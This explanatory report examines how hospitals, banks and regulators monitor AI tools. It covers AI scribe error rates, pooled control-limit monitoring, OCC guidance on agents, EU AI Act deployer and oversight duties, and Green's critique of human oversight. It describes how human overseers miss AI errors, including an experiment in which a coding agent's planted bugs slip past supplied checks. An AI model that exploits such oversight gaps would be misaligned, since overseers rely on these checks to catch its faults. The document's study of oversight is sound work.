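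Estimates of how often AI scribes invent things vary. *Beyond human ears* cites studies with rates of around 1% to 3%, but some of those studies counted only factual errors, while others also counted omissions and inconsistencies. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* compared six products for primary care and found that none was consistently free of errors and that all six left something out at least once.

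Omissions are harder to catch than inventions because the doctor has to remember what the patient said. Missing alerts are likewise harder to catch than false ones.

However, doctors may check an AI scribe's notes carelessly because most are accurate, whereas clinicians ignore sepsis alerts partly because most are false. Suppose a scribe invents something in 2% of notes and a doctor signs 20 notes a day. The doctor will get a note with an invention about once every two and a half days, and skimming the notes in between will save time without missing any inventions. Automation bias is therefore a bigger concern with scribes than alert fatigue.

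### How closely clinicians check the drafts

*Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* describes an earlier analysis by the same team, which found that clinicians edited most AI-drafted notes before signing them. They changed the assessment and plan most heavily, where the doctor records what is wrong and what to do about it. Some used the AI only for sections where they considered it reliable. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found frequent corrections to names, drug doses and details of tests, but also many layout changes, such as turning paragraphs into lists.

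Like an override, an edit is therefore ambiguous. A doctor who shortens a paragraph has read it but may not have checked the dose, and an unedited note may be accurate or unread. A hospital that tracks only the share of text its doctors change can't tell these cases apart. It would learn more by comparing a sample of signed notes with the recordings to see which errors the doctors missed.

A sample of AI outputs has to be large to find rare errors. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a two-month pilot in 2024 in which 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of them. They looked for wrongly included material, omissions, inventions and bias, and scored each error from 0 to 5 by the harm it could cause if nobody corrected it. This is a practical way to find common problems. But if one note in 1,000 contained a dangerous error,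 the pilot would have produced seven or eight such notes, and a random sample of 356 would include none of them about 70% of the time.

### Monitoring a skill instead of a tool

*Large language models require a new form of oversight* proposes getting more data by combining tools that do similar work, partly because the usual account of drift fits language models poorly. Unlike a sepsis model, a general language model was never fitted to a particular group of patients, and its performance depends more on the prompt, the setting and how current its knowledge is. It may still behave differently across patient groups in ways that are hard to predict.

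In the paper's hypothetical example, a hospital uses a language model to summarize hospital stays, draft visit notes and write discharge instructions. Each tool occasionally leaves something out, but too rarely for anyone to see a pattern. When staff pool reports of omissions from all three tools, they find that the omissions happen when the input is too long, so they shorten the input for all three.

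Control limits show why pooling can help. Suppose three tools each normally have four reported omissions a month. The upper limit for each tool is 4 + 3 × √4, or 10, so a month with eight reports looks normal. The limit for the three together is 12 + 3 × √12, or about 22. If all three have eight reports in the same month, the total is 24, which is over the limit.

Pooling reports can also hide a fault in one tool. If one tool has 11 reports and the other two have four each, the first is over its own limit but the total is only 19. The coding errors in UW Health's AI-drafted notes, for example, came from a change to one template. A hospital needs both pooled and separate counts, and the proposal keeps separate monitoring for very high-risk uses.

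The paper suggests handling the volume of outputs by having a second language model screen them and pass suspicious ones to people. Staff would have to test the second model too, since it could miss the same errors as the first. Nobody has settled which skills to track or what thresholds to use, and the paper reports no trial of the whole approach.

Hospitals don't always know when a vendor has changed a model, so they can't rely on update dates alone to decide when to review it. The paper recommends checking related models when one shows a weakness, because many language models learn from similar data.

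### Agents

With AI agents, which carry out tasks themselves, there may be no draft to check. The 2026 bank guidance leaves out both generative AI and agents. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, said in the accompanying bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), that the agencies planned to ask for information on how banks use both. In November, the OCC (2026) published a framework for its examiners that mainly concerns such systems. It advises examiners to consider what a system can do, not only how sophisticated it is. A simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

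Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) describes a framework that distinguishes two kinds of human control. With a "human in the loop", a person approves an output or action before it takes effect, which is a form of case review. With a "human on the loop", a person actively monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene, which combines system monitoring with some governance authority. The framework sets no requirements for banks, but it suggests that they name an owner for each use and monitor both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm.

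The hospital evidence is a limited guide to AI agents, because nearly all the tools in it left the final action to a clinician. When no person takes that final step, an organization loses the kind of user reports that revealed most known alert malfunctions in hospitals. It then depends much more on its logs and on whoever reads them.

### Which findings carry over

The findings about responsibility apply best to other organizations. Wells Fargo's failed repair, the spread of accountability at British financial firms and the hospital cases all point to the need for a named person who checks the results and can get a fault fixed. The difference between visible and silent failures also applies well, since a borrower who never gets an offer sees as little as a doctor who never gets an alert. The danger of changes made elsewhere in the software applies well too.

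Findings about drift apply fairly directly to credit scores and other models fitted to past cases. They apply less directly to language models, whose behavior can change because of a new prompt or an unannounced update.

The hospital findings on override rates and alert fatigue apply mostly to tools that issue alerts. A team whose tool frequently interrupts it with warnings, such as a bank's fraud team, can expect similar problems, but it can't predict its own rates from the hospital percentages. Counting outputs also works less well for tools that don't issue alerts. It can help reveal a broken alert, which often fires too much or too little, but an AI scribe produces one note per visit whether the notes are good or bad, so somebody has to check the quality of tools like this by reading a sample of their output.

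## What the law requires of organizations that deploy AI

Hospitals have mostly decided for themselves how closely to monitor their software, but those in the European Union will soon have less choice. Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires organizations that use high-risk AI systems to monitor them. It covers a bank's credit score or an employer's hiring tool as well as a hospital's sepsis model. In July 2026 the Digital Omnibus on AI amended the Act, postponing these duties and changing several others. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the Act as amended.

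### What Article 26 requires

Some of a deployer's duties apply all the time, while others begin only when the deployer learns something.

| A deployer must | When |
|---|---|
| Use the system according to the provider's instructions | Always |
| Assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | Always |
| Monitor the system's operation on the basis of the instructions | Always |
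| Make sure input data are relevant and sufficiently representative | As far as it controls the data |
| Keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months | As far as it controls the logs |
| Suspend use and tell the provider or distributor and the authority | When it has reason to consider that the system may present a risk |
| Tell the provider immediately, then the importer or distributor and the authority | When it has identified a serious incident |

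An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious damage to property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights law. Employers must tell workers before using a high-risk system on them, and public authorities must register the systems they use.

The duty on input data would apply to the invented ward where the laboratory renamed a blood test. The hospital controls its own test names, so it would have to make sure the deterioration score still received the results it needed. A result that the software can't read has little relevance to its purpose, although the lawmakers who chose the word "representative" were probably thinking more of data from the wrong patients than of renamed tests.

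Six months of logs may be too little to reveal a slow failure. If Brigham had kept only that much, the researchers who found the amiodarone fault in February 2013 could have looked back only to August 2012, well over a year after alerts began to go missing, and would have had no normal period for comparison. The flu vaccine reminder in Oregon fired only in season, so an analyst would need more than a year of logs to compare one winter with the last. But the Act also requires deployers to keep logs for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system, which could be longer than six months.

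### How the provider's monitoring fits in

Article 72 requires the provider to run its own monitoring. The provider must follow a written plan to actively collect, document and analyze data on how the system performs throughout its lifetime. Deployers can supply some of these data, and they must inform the provider "where relevant".

Neither article specifies what data a hospital should send or how often. Before the amendment, the European Commission was supposed to adopt binding rules on the provider's plan by February 2026. It now has until September 2, 2027, to publish guidance with a template. Until then, a hospital and a vendor can each wait for the other to start, as the radiologists interviewed in 2024 described. The Commission could prevent this by using the template to tell vendors to list which figures they need from each hospital and how often.

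The duties of providers and deployers are also linked when a serious incident occurs. The provider generally has to report it to the authority within 15 days, or 10 days if someone died. That period can begin when the deployer becomes aware of the incident, so a hospital that is slow to tell the provider may leave it less time to report.

For medical devices, the Act limits this reporting to breaches of fundamental rights law, because device law already has a system for reporting harm to patients. The Act is unclear on whether the same limit applies to a hospital's duty to inform the vendor.

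When a medical tool uses a general-purpose language model, the supply chain also includes the model's developer. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (Khan and Saeed, 2026) advises buyers to demand the model's documentation in the contract, since the company that built the medical tool may have no other way to get it.

A hospital also becomes a provider if it gives a general-purpose model a medical purpose or substantially modifies a high-risk system. Tuning a sepsis model's threshold probably isn't a substantial modification if the vendor planned for hospitals to do so.

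### Which hospital tools are high-risk

The Act covers only software that "infers" from its input how to produce an output. Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, exclude software that only follows rules written by people. The Act would therefore probably not cover the amiodarone reminder or most of the other broken alerts in the American studies.

It is less clear whether a regression such as the Deterioration Index counts as an AI system. The Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude some uses of logistic regression from the definition, but predicting which patients will deteriorate may not be one of those uses.

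Khan and Saeed explain that an AI system can be high-risk in two main ways. First, it may be a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, if the law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. EU device law usually requires this for software that informs diagnosis or treatment. Second, its use may be listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes hiring, credit scoring and emergency triage.

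| Hospital tool | Likely position | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rule that reminds doctors to order a thyroid test | Outside the Act | People wrote the rule |
| Learned sepsis model from a vendor | High-risk | Medical device that needs outside assessment |
| AI that ranks emergency patients by urgency | High-risk | Annex III lists emergency triage |
| AI scribe that only drafts notes | Usually not high-risk | Gives no clinical advice |
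| AI that schedules beds | Usually not high-risk | Administrative, unless it affects patients' care |

A language model may become medical device software if it starts to give advice about a particular patient.

Tools that a hospital builds for its own patients may fall outside the high-risk category. EU device law exempts them from outside assessment under certain conditions, and the product route into that category applies only where such assessment is mandatory. Fewer duties might then apply to a neural network like Duke's Sepsis Watch than to a similar product from a vendor, although the hospital would have no vendor to help monitor it.

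The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give more detail on these categories. According to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026), the draft interprets the outside-assessment test broadly, so the test covers more products than businesses may have assumed. The guidelines won't be binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

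Other laws can still cover simple alerts. In a 2017 case involving Philips France, the Court of Justice ruled that software which checks a patient's data for drug interactions or excessive doses can be a medical device. The software's maker then has safety duties under device law, but Article 26 doesn't require the hospital to monitor the software. Most of the best-documented failures are therefore in tools that the Act's monitoring duty doesn't cover.

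### When the duties start

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) came into force on July 27, 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The duties for high-risk systems listed in Annex III now start on December 2, 2027, and those for high-risk products, including medical devices, on August 2, 2028. A triage tool that belongs to both groups would presumably have to meet the earlier date. In the recitals, lawmakers attribute the heavier than expected burden on companies to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

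Many existing tools will be exempt even after those dates. The Act applies to a high-risk system already on the market or in service only if its design changes significantly afterward. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless, though whether a public hospital counts as a public authority may depend on the country. If a private hospital installs a sepsis model in 2027 and the vendor never redesigns it, the hospital could still be using it in 2035 with no duty under Article 26 to monitor it.

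This exemption is poorly suited to dealing with drift, because an old model that nobody updates is the most likely to no longer have its original team and to be used on patients unlike those in its training data.

The Omnibus also weakened the duty on AI literacy, which has applied to deployers of all AI systems since February 2025. Deployers previously had to do their best to ensure "a sufficient level" of AI literacy among their staff. They now have to take measures to support the development of their staff's AI literacy, but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a given level. Article 26 will still require people who oversee high-risk systems to have the necessary competence and training.

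Another change lets the Commission limit some of the AI Act's requirements for medical devices where device law already protects people at least as well. It must specify these cases by August 2, 2027. This power covers Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, so the Commission can't use it to remove a hospital's duties under Article 26 or a vendor's under Article 72. But it could limit Article 13's requirements for instructions for use, and the hospital's monitoring duty depends on those instructions.

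One amendment should make monitoring easier. Deployers may now use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to look for bias in a system if this is strictly necessary and they follow strict safeguards. This gives hospitals a clearer legal basis for checking whether a sepsis model works worse for some patients, though it doesn't require them to check.

The European Commission (2026) mentions in its draft on classification that separate future guidelines will cover the obligations of providers and deployers. Those guidelines could settle several problems that the amiodarone case raises.

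### The amiodarone alert as a legal test

The amiodarone alert missed patients from late 2010 until February 2013 because a drug code had changed and no one noticed the problem. If the alert had been a high-risk AI system that the hospital bought from a vendor, Article 26 would have required the hospital to suspend it and tell the vendor and the authority once the hospital had "reason to consider" that using it as instructed might present a risk.

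A missing reminder must first count as a risk under the Act, which takes its definition from EU product safety law. A product presents a risk if it could harm people more than is reasonable and acceptable for its intended purpose. Hospitals install such reminders because doctors sometimes forget, which weakens any argument the hospital could make that doctors are supposed to know when a thyroid test is due. Once alerts began to go missing, the thyroid reminder failed to appear about 40% of the time.

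The Commission's draft guidelines are some help, though they cover classification and not the duty to suspend. They include false negatives among a system's possible failures and list an "unforeseen input data format" as a cause, which is close to what happened with the drug code. They treat a system as dangerous if it prevents a protective response but exclude "minor service degradation". A missing reminder for a yearly blood test falls somewhere between the two. The duty to suspend requires only that the system "may" present a risk, so the hospital would probably have had reason to act once staff understood the fault.

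It is harder to say whether the hospital had reason to act earlier. If the duty begins only when someone at the hospital actually suspects a fault, it began in February 2013, one day before staff repaired the alert. That was too late to help the patients who had gone without reminders for more than two years.

The wording supports a stricter reading. Article 20 applies to providers that "consider or have reason to consider" that their system breaks the rules, so having reason to consider something must differ from actually considering it. The duty to report serious incidents, by contrast, applies when a deployer has "identified" one. On this reading, a hospital would have reason to act as soon as it held facts that would worry a competent person.

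Even so, it is unclear what Brigham knew. Its records included the number of alerts, but nobody had graphed it, and the slow decline might have taken a year or more to become noticeable. Whoever changed the drug code presumably didn't know that the alert used it. The lead test reminder would be an easier case because it stopped completely. A court would also have to decide whose knowledge counts, since users at Brigham often knew about malfunctions that the hospital's leaders had not heard of.

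Another gap in the duty to suspend is that it covers only risks from using a system "in accordance with the instructions". If the vendor had told the hospital to update the alert whenever a drug code changed, the hospital was not following the instructions, so on a literal reading the duty would not apply. The hospital would instead have broken its duty to follow the instructions, and that duty applies regardless of what the hospital knew.

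Suspending the alert could have harmed the patients it still worked for by removing their reminders. When an alert misses patients, it is often safer to leave it on, warn the staff and search the records for the people it missed. Article 26 has no exception for such cases.

Brigham had written its own software, so if the alert had been high-risk, the hospital would have been its provider as well as its deployer, and Article 72 would have required it to collect and analyze performance data. This duty suits a silent failure much better than the duty to suspend does, because it applies before anyone suspects a problem.

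### Whether the law rewards not looking

Two hospitals could have the same fault in a high-risk tool. If one charts the tool's alerts and finds the fault within a month, it has to suspend the tool and report the fault to the authority, while the other, which never checks, has nothing to report. A hospital inclined toward the strategic ignorance that Owens and colleagues describe would therefore prefer not to check.

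A hospital that does not monitor its AI system may already be breaking the law, even if nothing has gone wrong, because the duty to monitor applies from the first day of use. Breaking Article 26 of the EU AI Act can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A private hospital group with a turnover of €2 billion could face a fine of up to €60 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts.

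The rules for setting fines also favor hospitals that check their AI systems for problems. Authorities must consider how long the infringement lasted, whether the organization was negligent, what safeguards it had and whether it reported the problem itself.

This reply works only if authorities find hospitals that don't monitor. Silent faults lead to few complaints, so an authority may have no reason to visit. Suppose it inspects a random 2% of hospitals each year. A hospital with a fault that lasts three years would have a 94% chance of not being inspected in that time (0.98³ = 0.94). Article 26 also doesn't explicitly require deployers to document their monitoring, as Article 72 does for providers, so an inspector may find little beyond the logs. And each country decides how far its authorities can fine public bodies, which may include many hospitals.

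Hospitals probably also gain little by not looking for malfunctions. Few would give up monitoring just to avoid reporting the handful a year that the Oregon study suggests. But managers have little reason to hire the analysts they lack when authorities rarely check that a duty is met.

Authorities could improve monitoring without a new law. Deployers must cooperate with them, so an authority could ask every hospital for its latest monitoring results on one high-risk tool and identify hospitals that had never monitored it.

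### An overseer for each system, but no owner

Article 26 requires a deployer to assign human oversight to particular people, but it makes the organization as a whole responsible for monitoring. Because the Act leaves deployers free to organize their own staff, a hospital could name the nurses who respond to sepsis alerts as its overseers and assign nobody to look at the monthly totals. Article 14 requires providers to design systems so that overseers can detect anomalies, which suggests that overseers should do some system monitoring. But nurses who see only their own patients' alerts can't do much of it.

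The Act is stricter with providers. Article 17 requires them to have a written framework that sets out the responsibilities of managers and staff, including for monitoring after sale. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further for companies whose models pose systemic risks. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), these companies must assign responsibility for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. They must also give the people responsible enough staff, money and information.

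Article 26 has no equivalent for deployers. It does require "the necessary support" for overseers, which a court could interpret to include working hours. A hospital could easily do more than the article requires by making one overseer responsible for monitoring the system and giving that person the log and the power to pause the tool.

Article 27 comes closer to requiring such arrangements, but only for some deployers. Public bodies and private organizations that provide public services must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use most Annex III systems. Organizations that use AI to score people's credit or to price life and health insurance must do the same. They must all describe who might be harmed, how human oversight will work, and what they will do if something goes wrong, including their internal governance and complaint procedures. They must send the results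 to the authority and update the assessment if any of this information changes.

A public hospital would have to carry out an Article 27 fundamental rights impact assessment for an AI tool that ranks emergency patients, but not for a sepsis model that is high-risk only because it is a medical device. The assessment describes only what the hospital intends to do, not what it later did. The Omnibus allows deployers to reuse parts of a data protection assessment, which saves work but could encourage copying. Article 27 isn't on the Act's list of provisions that carry the €15 million fine, so each country has to set its own penalty.

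The monitoring duty is also only as detailed as the provider's instructions. These might require a hospital to compare the sepsis model's alerts with patients' diagnoses every quarter. But if they only require it to confirm that the software is running, the hospital could do that, miss a large fall in accuracy, and still claim to have monitored the system "on the basis of the instructions".

Article 13 requires the instructions to include the accuracy the provider expects, the human oversight measures, any necessary maintenance and how often to do it, and, where relevant, how to collect and interpret the logs. Hospitals can compare their own results with the accuracy figure. But the Act doesn't list a monitoring schedule or warning thresholds among the required contents, and a provider may prefer not to set thresholds that its own product could fail.

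A bank or other financial institution already subject to EU rules on internal governance fulfills the monitoring duty in Article 26 by complying with those rules. Whether a bank has to name an owner for its credit model therefore depends on financial law.

### Duties on deployers in the United States

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 26. The closest federal rule for hospitals is one that the Department of Health and Human Services adopted in 2024 under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health programs that receive federal money. From May 2025, the rule required hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify decision support tools that use race, sex, age, disability or similar characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using those tools.

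In one respect this rule is broader than the EU Act, since it covers any tool that supports clinical decisions, automated or not, including written rules like those behind the broken alerts at Brigham. But it concerns discrimination, not whether a tool works. Because the lead test reminder used the child's age, a hospital might have had to consider whether that was fair, but the rule would not have required anyone to check that the reminder still appeared.

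From January 2025, another federal rule required developers of certified health record software to tell users how the predictive tools they supply were developed and tested. The rule aims to give hospitals better information, which they need to judge whether their own results are normal. In December 2025 ASTP, the federal office responsible, proposed removing these requirements as part of a wider cut in regulation. If they were removed, hospitals would have to get the same information through their contracts, and a 25-bed hospital has much less power to demand it than a large health system.

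Colorado's AI law, as originally passed in 2024, was closer to the European approach. It required deployers of AI used in important decisions, such as hiring and lending, to have a risk management program, review each system for discrimination at least once a year, and tell the state's attorney general if they found any. The annual review reduces the advantage of not looking for discrimination, because it is required even when the deployer doesn't suspect a problem. However, the law exempted some health care recommendations that a clinician must act on, which would exclude many hospital alerts. Legislators postponed the law's start from February to June 30, 2026, so organizations in Colorado need to consult the current text rather than the 2024 version.

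California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most advanced "frontier" AI models, but these laws apply to the companies that develop the models, not to a hospital or bank that uses one.

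## What human oversight rules ask of a person, and whether people can do it

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires a hospital to assign oversight of each high-risk system to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 14 describes what those people should be able to do. It applies to providers, who must design their systems so that people can oversee them effectively.

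### What Article 14 requires

Oversight should prevent or minimize risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. The European Commission's *Article 14* lists five things overseers must be able to do.

| Overseers must be able to | Example: a deterioration alert |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, so that they can detect anomalies and unexpected performance | Know that the alert catches only one event in five, and notice if it starts to catch fewer |
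| Remain aware of automation bias | Examine a patient who looks ill but has a low score |
| Interpret the output correctly | Know that a score of 65 does not mean a 65% risk |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Dismiss an alert for a patient who is clearly recovering |
| Intervene in its operation or halt it safely with a "stop" button or similar procedure | Pause the alert on a ward |

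The list covers case review, system monitoring and part of governance authority. The Act doesn't require one person to do all of this, so a hospital could have nurses judge the alerts, an analyst watch the totals and a senior doctor hold the power to pause the system.

Before selling the system, the provider can build oversight measures into it, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, a vendor could add a screen that shows monthly alert counts, or instruct hospitals to chart the counts from the log. The hospital then supplies the staff to oversee the system. A night nurse can pause it only if the vendor has built a pause button and the hospital has given the nurse permission to press it.

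The provider has to enable overseers to do these things only "as appropriate and proportionate", and people who are able to detect a fault may still miss it. Article 14 is stricter about AI that identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although the law can exempt police and border authorities. If each checker misses 30% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both miss only 9%. But a second checker who sees the first one's answer may agree with it.

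### Five premises

An overseer who meets the description in Article 14 will reduce harm only if several things are true:

- The overseer can recognize a wrong output.
- The overseer has time to check.
- The overseer has the authority to act.
- The overseer uses that authority.
- Someone learns from the pattern of overrides.

In *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes cases where similar assumptions failed. Most come from outside hospitals, so they are a useful comparison.

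Clinicians recognize wrong outputs well in some situations and badly in others. In Seoul, doctors overrode nearly all the irrelevant medication alerts but also more than half of the relevant ones. Plausible wrong advice is harder to resist. Sánchez reports that in the mammogram experiment, even moderately experienced radiologists chose the correct category only 24.8% of the time when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 81.3% when it was right.

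**Having time.** Nurses in Duke's emergency department were too busy to use the sepsis tool built for them. Staff using Epic's newer sepsis model would have to evaluate 21 to 35 high scores to find one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. At five minutes each, that would take about 1¾ to 3 hours. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) suggests setting a maximum workload per shift and giving people no other tasks while they oversee a system. Ward nurses can't meet the second condition because they are also looking after patients.

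**Having authority.** Clinicians can usually dismiss an alert, but few can switch off the system that produces it. Even formal permission may not be enough. From 2014 to 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers could override it, but EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited this because they feared scrutiny from their superiors. The checklist therefore recommends that operators be able to halt a whole system without risk of reprisal.

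Hospital clinicians override most alerts, so they are not reluctant to overrule a system. In 95% of cases, by contrast, Spanish police followed the recommendations of an algorithm that assesses the risk of domestic violence. This may be because dismissing an alert lets a clinician get back to work, while a police officer who lowers a risk rating may be blamed if the victim is attacked. Employers' interests matter too. In an EU study of 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, participants were no more likely to follow an AI designed to be fair than one that wasn't, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness.

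The hospital record gives the least support to the premise that organizations learn from overrides. At Mayo, for example, the alert about unverified home medications kept interrupting staff even though they almost always dismissed it. Article 14 gives overseers the power to override an output but doesn't explicitly require anyone to collect and study the overrides.

### A nurse who dismisses 95 of 100 alerts

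Suppose a nurse gets 100 alerts from a high-risk sepsis model, and seven of the patients are developing sepsis. She acts on five alerts, four of them correctly, and dismisses the other 95. She is right in 92 of those dismissals, or 97%, but she misses three of the seven patients with sepsis.

Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 sets a limit on how many outputs an overseer may override. If the nurse understood the model, had time to check each patient and could call a doctor, the hospital probably met its duty to assign oversight properly, even though she made three serious mistakes. If she dismissed each alert within two seconds because she had six other things to do, the hospital probably failed to give her the "necessary support". The override rate is the same in both cases, so an inspector would have to look at her workload, how quickly she dismissed the alerts, and some patients' charts.

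EDPS applies a stricter standard. If a system needs frequent human intervention to work correctly or avoid harm, the EDPS checklist classes its design as deficient and advises against using the system until the risks are under control. Whether this rules out the sepsis model depends on what happens when nobody intervenes. If the model ordered antibiotics automatically and the nurse had to cancel 95 of every 100 orders, nobody should use it. But an alert has no effect on treatment until somebody acts on it. At four minutes each, checking the 93 false alerts would take about six hours of nursing time, which a hospital might accept to treat four patients sooner.

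The hospital's position is weaker if most dismissals have the same avoidable cause, such as an alert that keeps firing for patients already on antibiotics. The nurse is still doing her part, but the hospital may have failed in its separate duty to monitor the system.

### An alert that never fired

On the hypothetical ward described earlier, a renamed blood test cut the deterioration score's alerts from 60 a month to 36. Most of the abilities listed in Article 14 would not help a nurse find this fault. She can't interpret or override an alert that never appeared, and using a stop button would only remove the remaining alerts. Awareness of automation bias might lead her to look more closely at patients without alerts, which could protect some of them but wouldn't reveal the cause. Only the ability to monitor the system for anomalies addresses the fault directly.

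Nobody can review every low score individually, though a vendor might argue that each one is also an output the nurse could have questioned. The software scores 30 patients every 15 minutes, producing 2,880 scores a day and, when it works properly, about two alerts.

If the score were a high-risk system, compliance would depend on who made the monthly count available and who was supposed to read it.

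| What the vendor did | What the hospital did | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Built a monthly count into the system and told hospitals to check it | Had an analyst check it and report to someone who could pause the score | Both complied, even if a small fault escaped them |
| Built the count and told hospitals to check it | Gave nobody access to it | The hospital broke its monitoring duty and probably its oversight duty |
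| Told hospitals to chart the count from the log | Never did so | The hospital broke its monitoring duty; the vendor probably complied |
| Provided no count and no instructions about one | Assigned trained nurses to respond to alerts | The vendor probably broke Article 14; the hospital may have complied on paper |

These are interpretations of the text, since the duties haven't started and no court has ruled on them. In the last case, the vendor could argue that a count wasn't "appropriate and proportionate". That argument would be weak, because a count is easy to provide and there are few other ways to notice missing alerts.

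### Green's critique

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, argues that rules of this kind can do harm. He examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms (Green 2021, final version 2022) and found that people are mostly unable to do the oversight required of them. He also found that, by relying on this oversight, the policies legitimize faulty and controversial algorithms.

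Suppose an agency wants to use an algorithm that often makes mistakes. Officials might reject it if it acted alone, but they approve it because an employee will review every decision. The employee then misses many of the mistakes. When the harm comes to light, the agency and the vendor can blame the employee who was supposed to prevent it. On this argument, the oversight policy made matters worse, because without it the agency would have had to defend the algorithm itself.

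EDPS gives examples that fit parts of this argument. IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended unsafe or incorrect cancer treatments in some cases. The companies behind it relied on oncologists to catch its errors, but many oncologists lacked the time, tools or understanding to challenge it. In Australia's "Robodebt" program, employees were formally responsible for reviewing automated debt notices to welfare recipients, but many issued them without a proper review because managers set volume targets. In hospitals, health record vendors have likewise argued that clinicians are responsible for decisions about patients.

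Green proposes replacing human oversight with "institutional oversight" as the main safeguard. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision and show evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only if it was approved. A hospital that followed the first step would have to test whether its nurses catch a sepsis model's mistakes before relying on them to do so. Article 14 requires "effective" oversight but doesn't explicitly require such a test.

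The hospital record supports Green's demand for evidence but also suggests that approval before launch is not enough. Hospitals already had committees that approved new alerts, but the amiodarone alert worked when it was new and broke later. An approval process would catch this kind of failure only if the hospital had to keep showing that the alert worked.

Governments still rely on human review. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) describes it as quickly becoming the default safeguard in American policy on government AI, from a White House framework to state bills.

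### Whether training and design can help

One reply to Green is that people oversee AI badly because organizations prepare them badly. An experiment with programmers gives this some support. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people with at least basic Python skills complete six tasks with an AI coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote one correct program, one with an error that the supplied checks caught, and one with an error they missed. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

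Participants fixed the hidden error in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round (28%). After seeing how their solutions had done, they fixed it in 18 of 35 tasks in the second round (51%). They ran checks beyond those supplied in roughly 92% of these tasks, at about the same rate in both rounds, but they chose better checks in the second.

In one task, for example, the agent's program was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance would not be zero. In five tasks, participants ran tests that produced evidence of the error but failed to recognize it.

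Part of the improvement may have come from practice, since there was no comparison group without feedback. But hospitals could easily try something similar. A nurse who dismisses a sepsis alert at the end of a shift may never learn what happened to the patient, but with a monthly list of outcomes, she would find out.

Hospitals should not rely on overseers' confidence. In 79% of the cases where participants missed a hidden error, they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. Vigilance also seemed to fade quickly after a visible failure. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence.

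Giving overseers more information doesn't necessarily help. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found that people checking an AI agent that operates a computer missed small errors with large effects when they had a long display of the agent's steps and summaries. Explanations can mislead too. In a 2021 experiment that EDPS describes, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for invented patients less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation. *Confirmation bias* (2025) also found, in two experiments, that it is hard to give useful help to people who know that an AI is usually right.

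Expertise may protect overseers better than a short course does. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, more advanced radiology residents had about one-tenth the odds of being misled. The study had only 20 residents, so the true effect could be much smaller. A hospital can't give a new overseer years of experience before the system goes live.

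Another method, used in airport security, is to keep inserting fictional threats into X-ray images of bags and tell screeners immediately whether they caught them. The EDPS recommends regular tests with planted errors, as long as they don't harm anyone or make operators perform worse. On a ward, a fake sepsis alert would take a nurse away from real patients, so hospitals would do better to use old cases in training. Fake alerts also don't test whether anyone notices when alerts are missing. To test that, a hospital could delete some alerts from a copy of the log and see whether the person who reads the monthly chart reports the drop.

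### Overseeing totals instead of cases

Green uses "human oversight" to mean people judging individual decisions, so one can also reply to his critique that people can oversee a system by looking at many outputs together. It is much easier to notice that a line on a graph has dropped than to decide whether one patient has sepsis. The hospital record supports this reply. Researchers at Brigham noticed the broken lead test reminder as soon as they saw its graph, and staff at UW Health noticed when the coding accuracy of AI-drafted notes fell.

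*Keeping an Eye on AI*, a 2026 framework by researchers in computer science, psychology, law and other fields, separates these kinds of work into layers. In "real-time oversight", a person corrects or stops single outputs. In "systemic oversight", people look for problems across many cases and retrain the model, redesign it or change how staff use it. "Compliance oversight" means enforcing laws and contracts.

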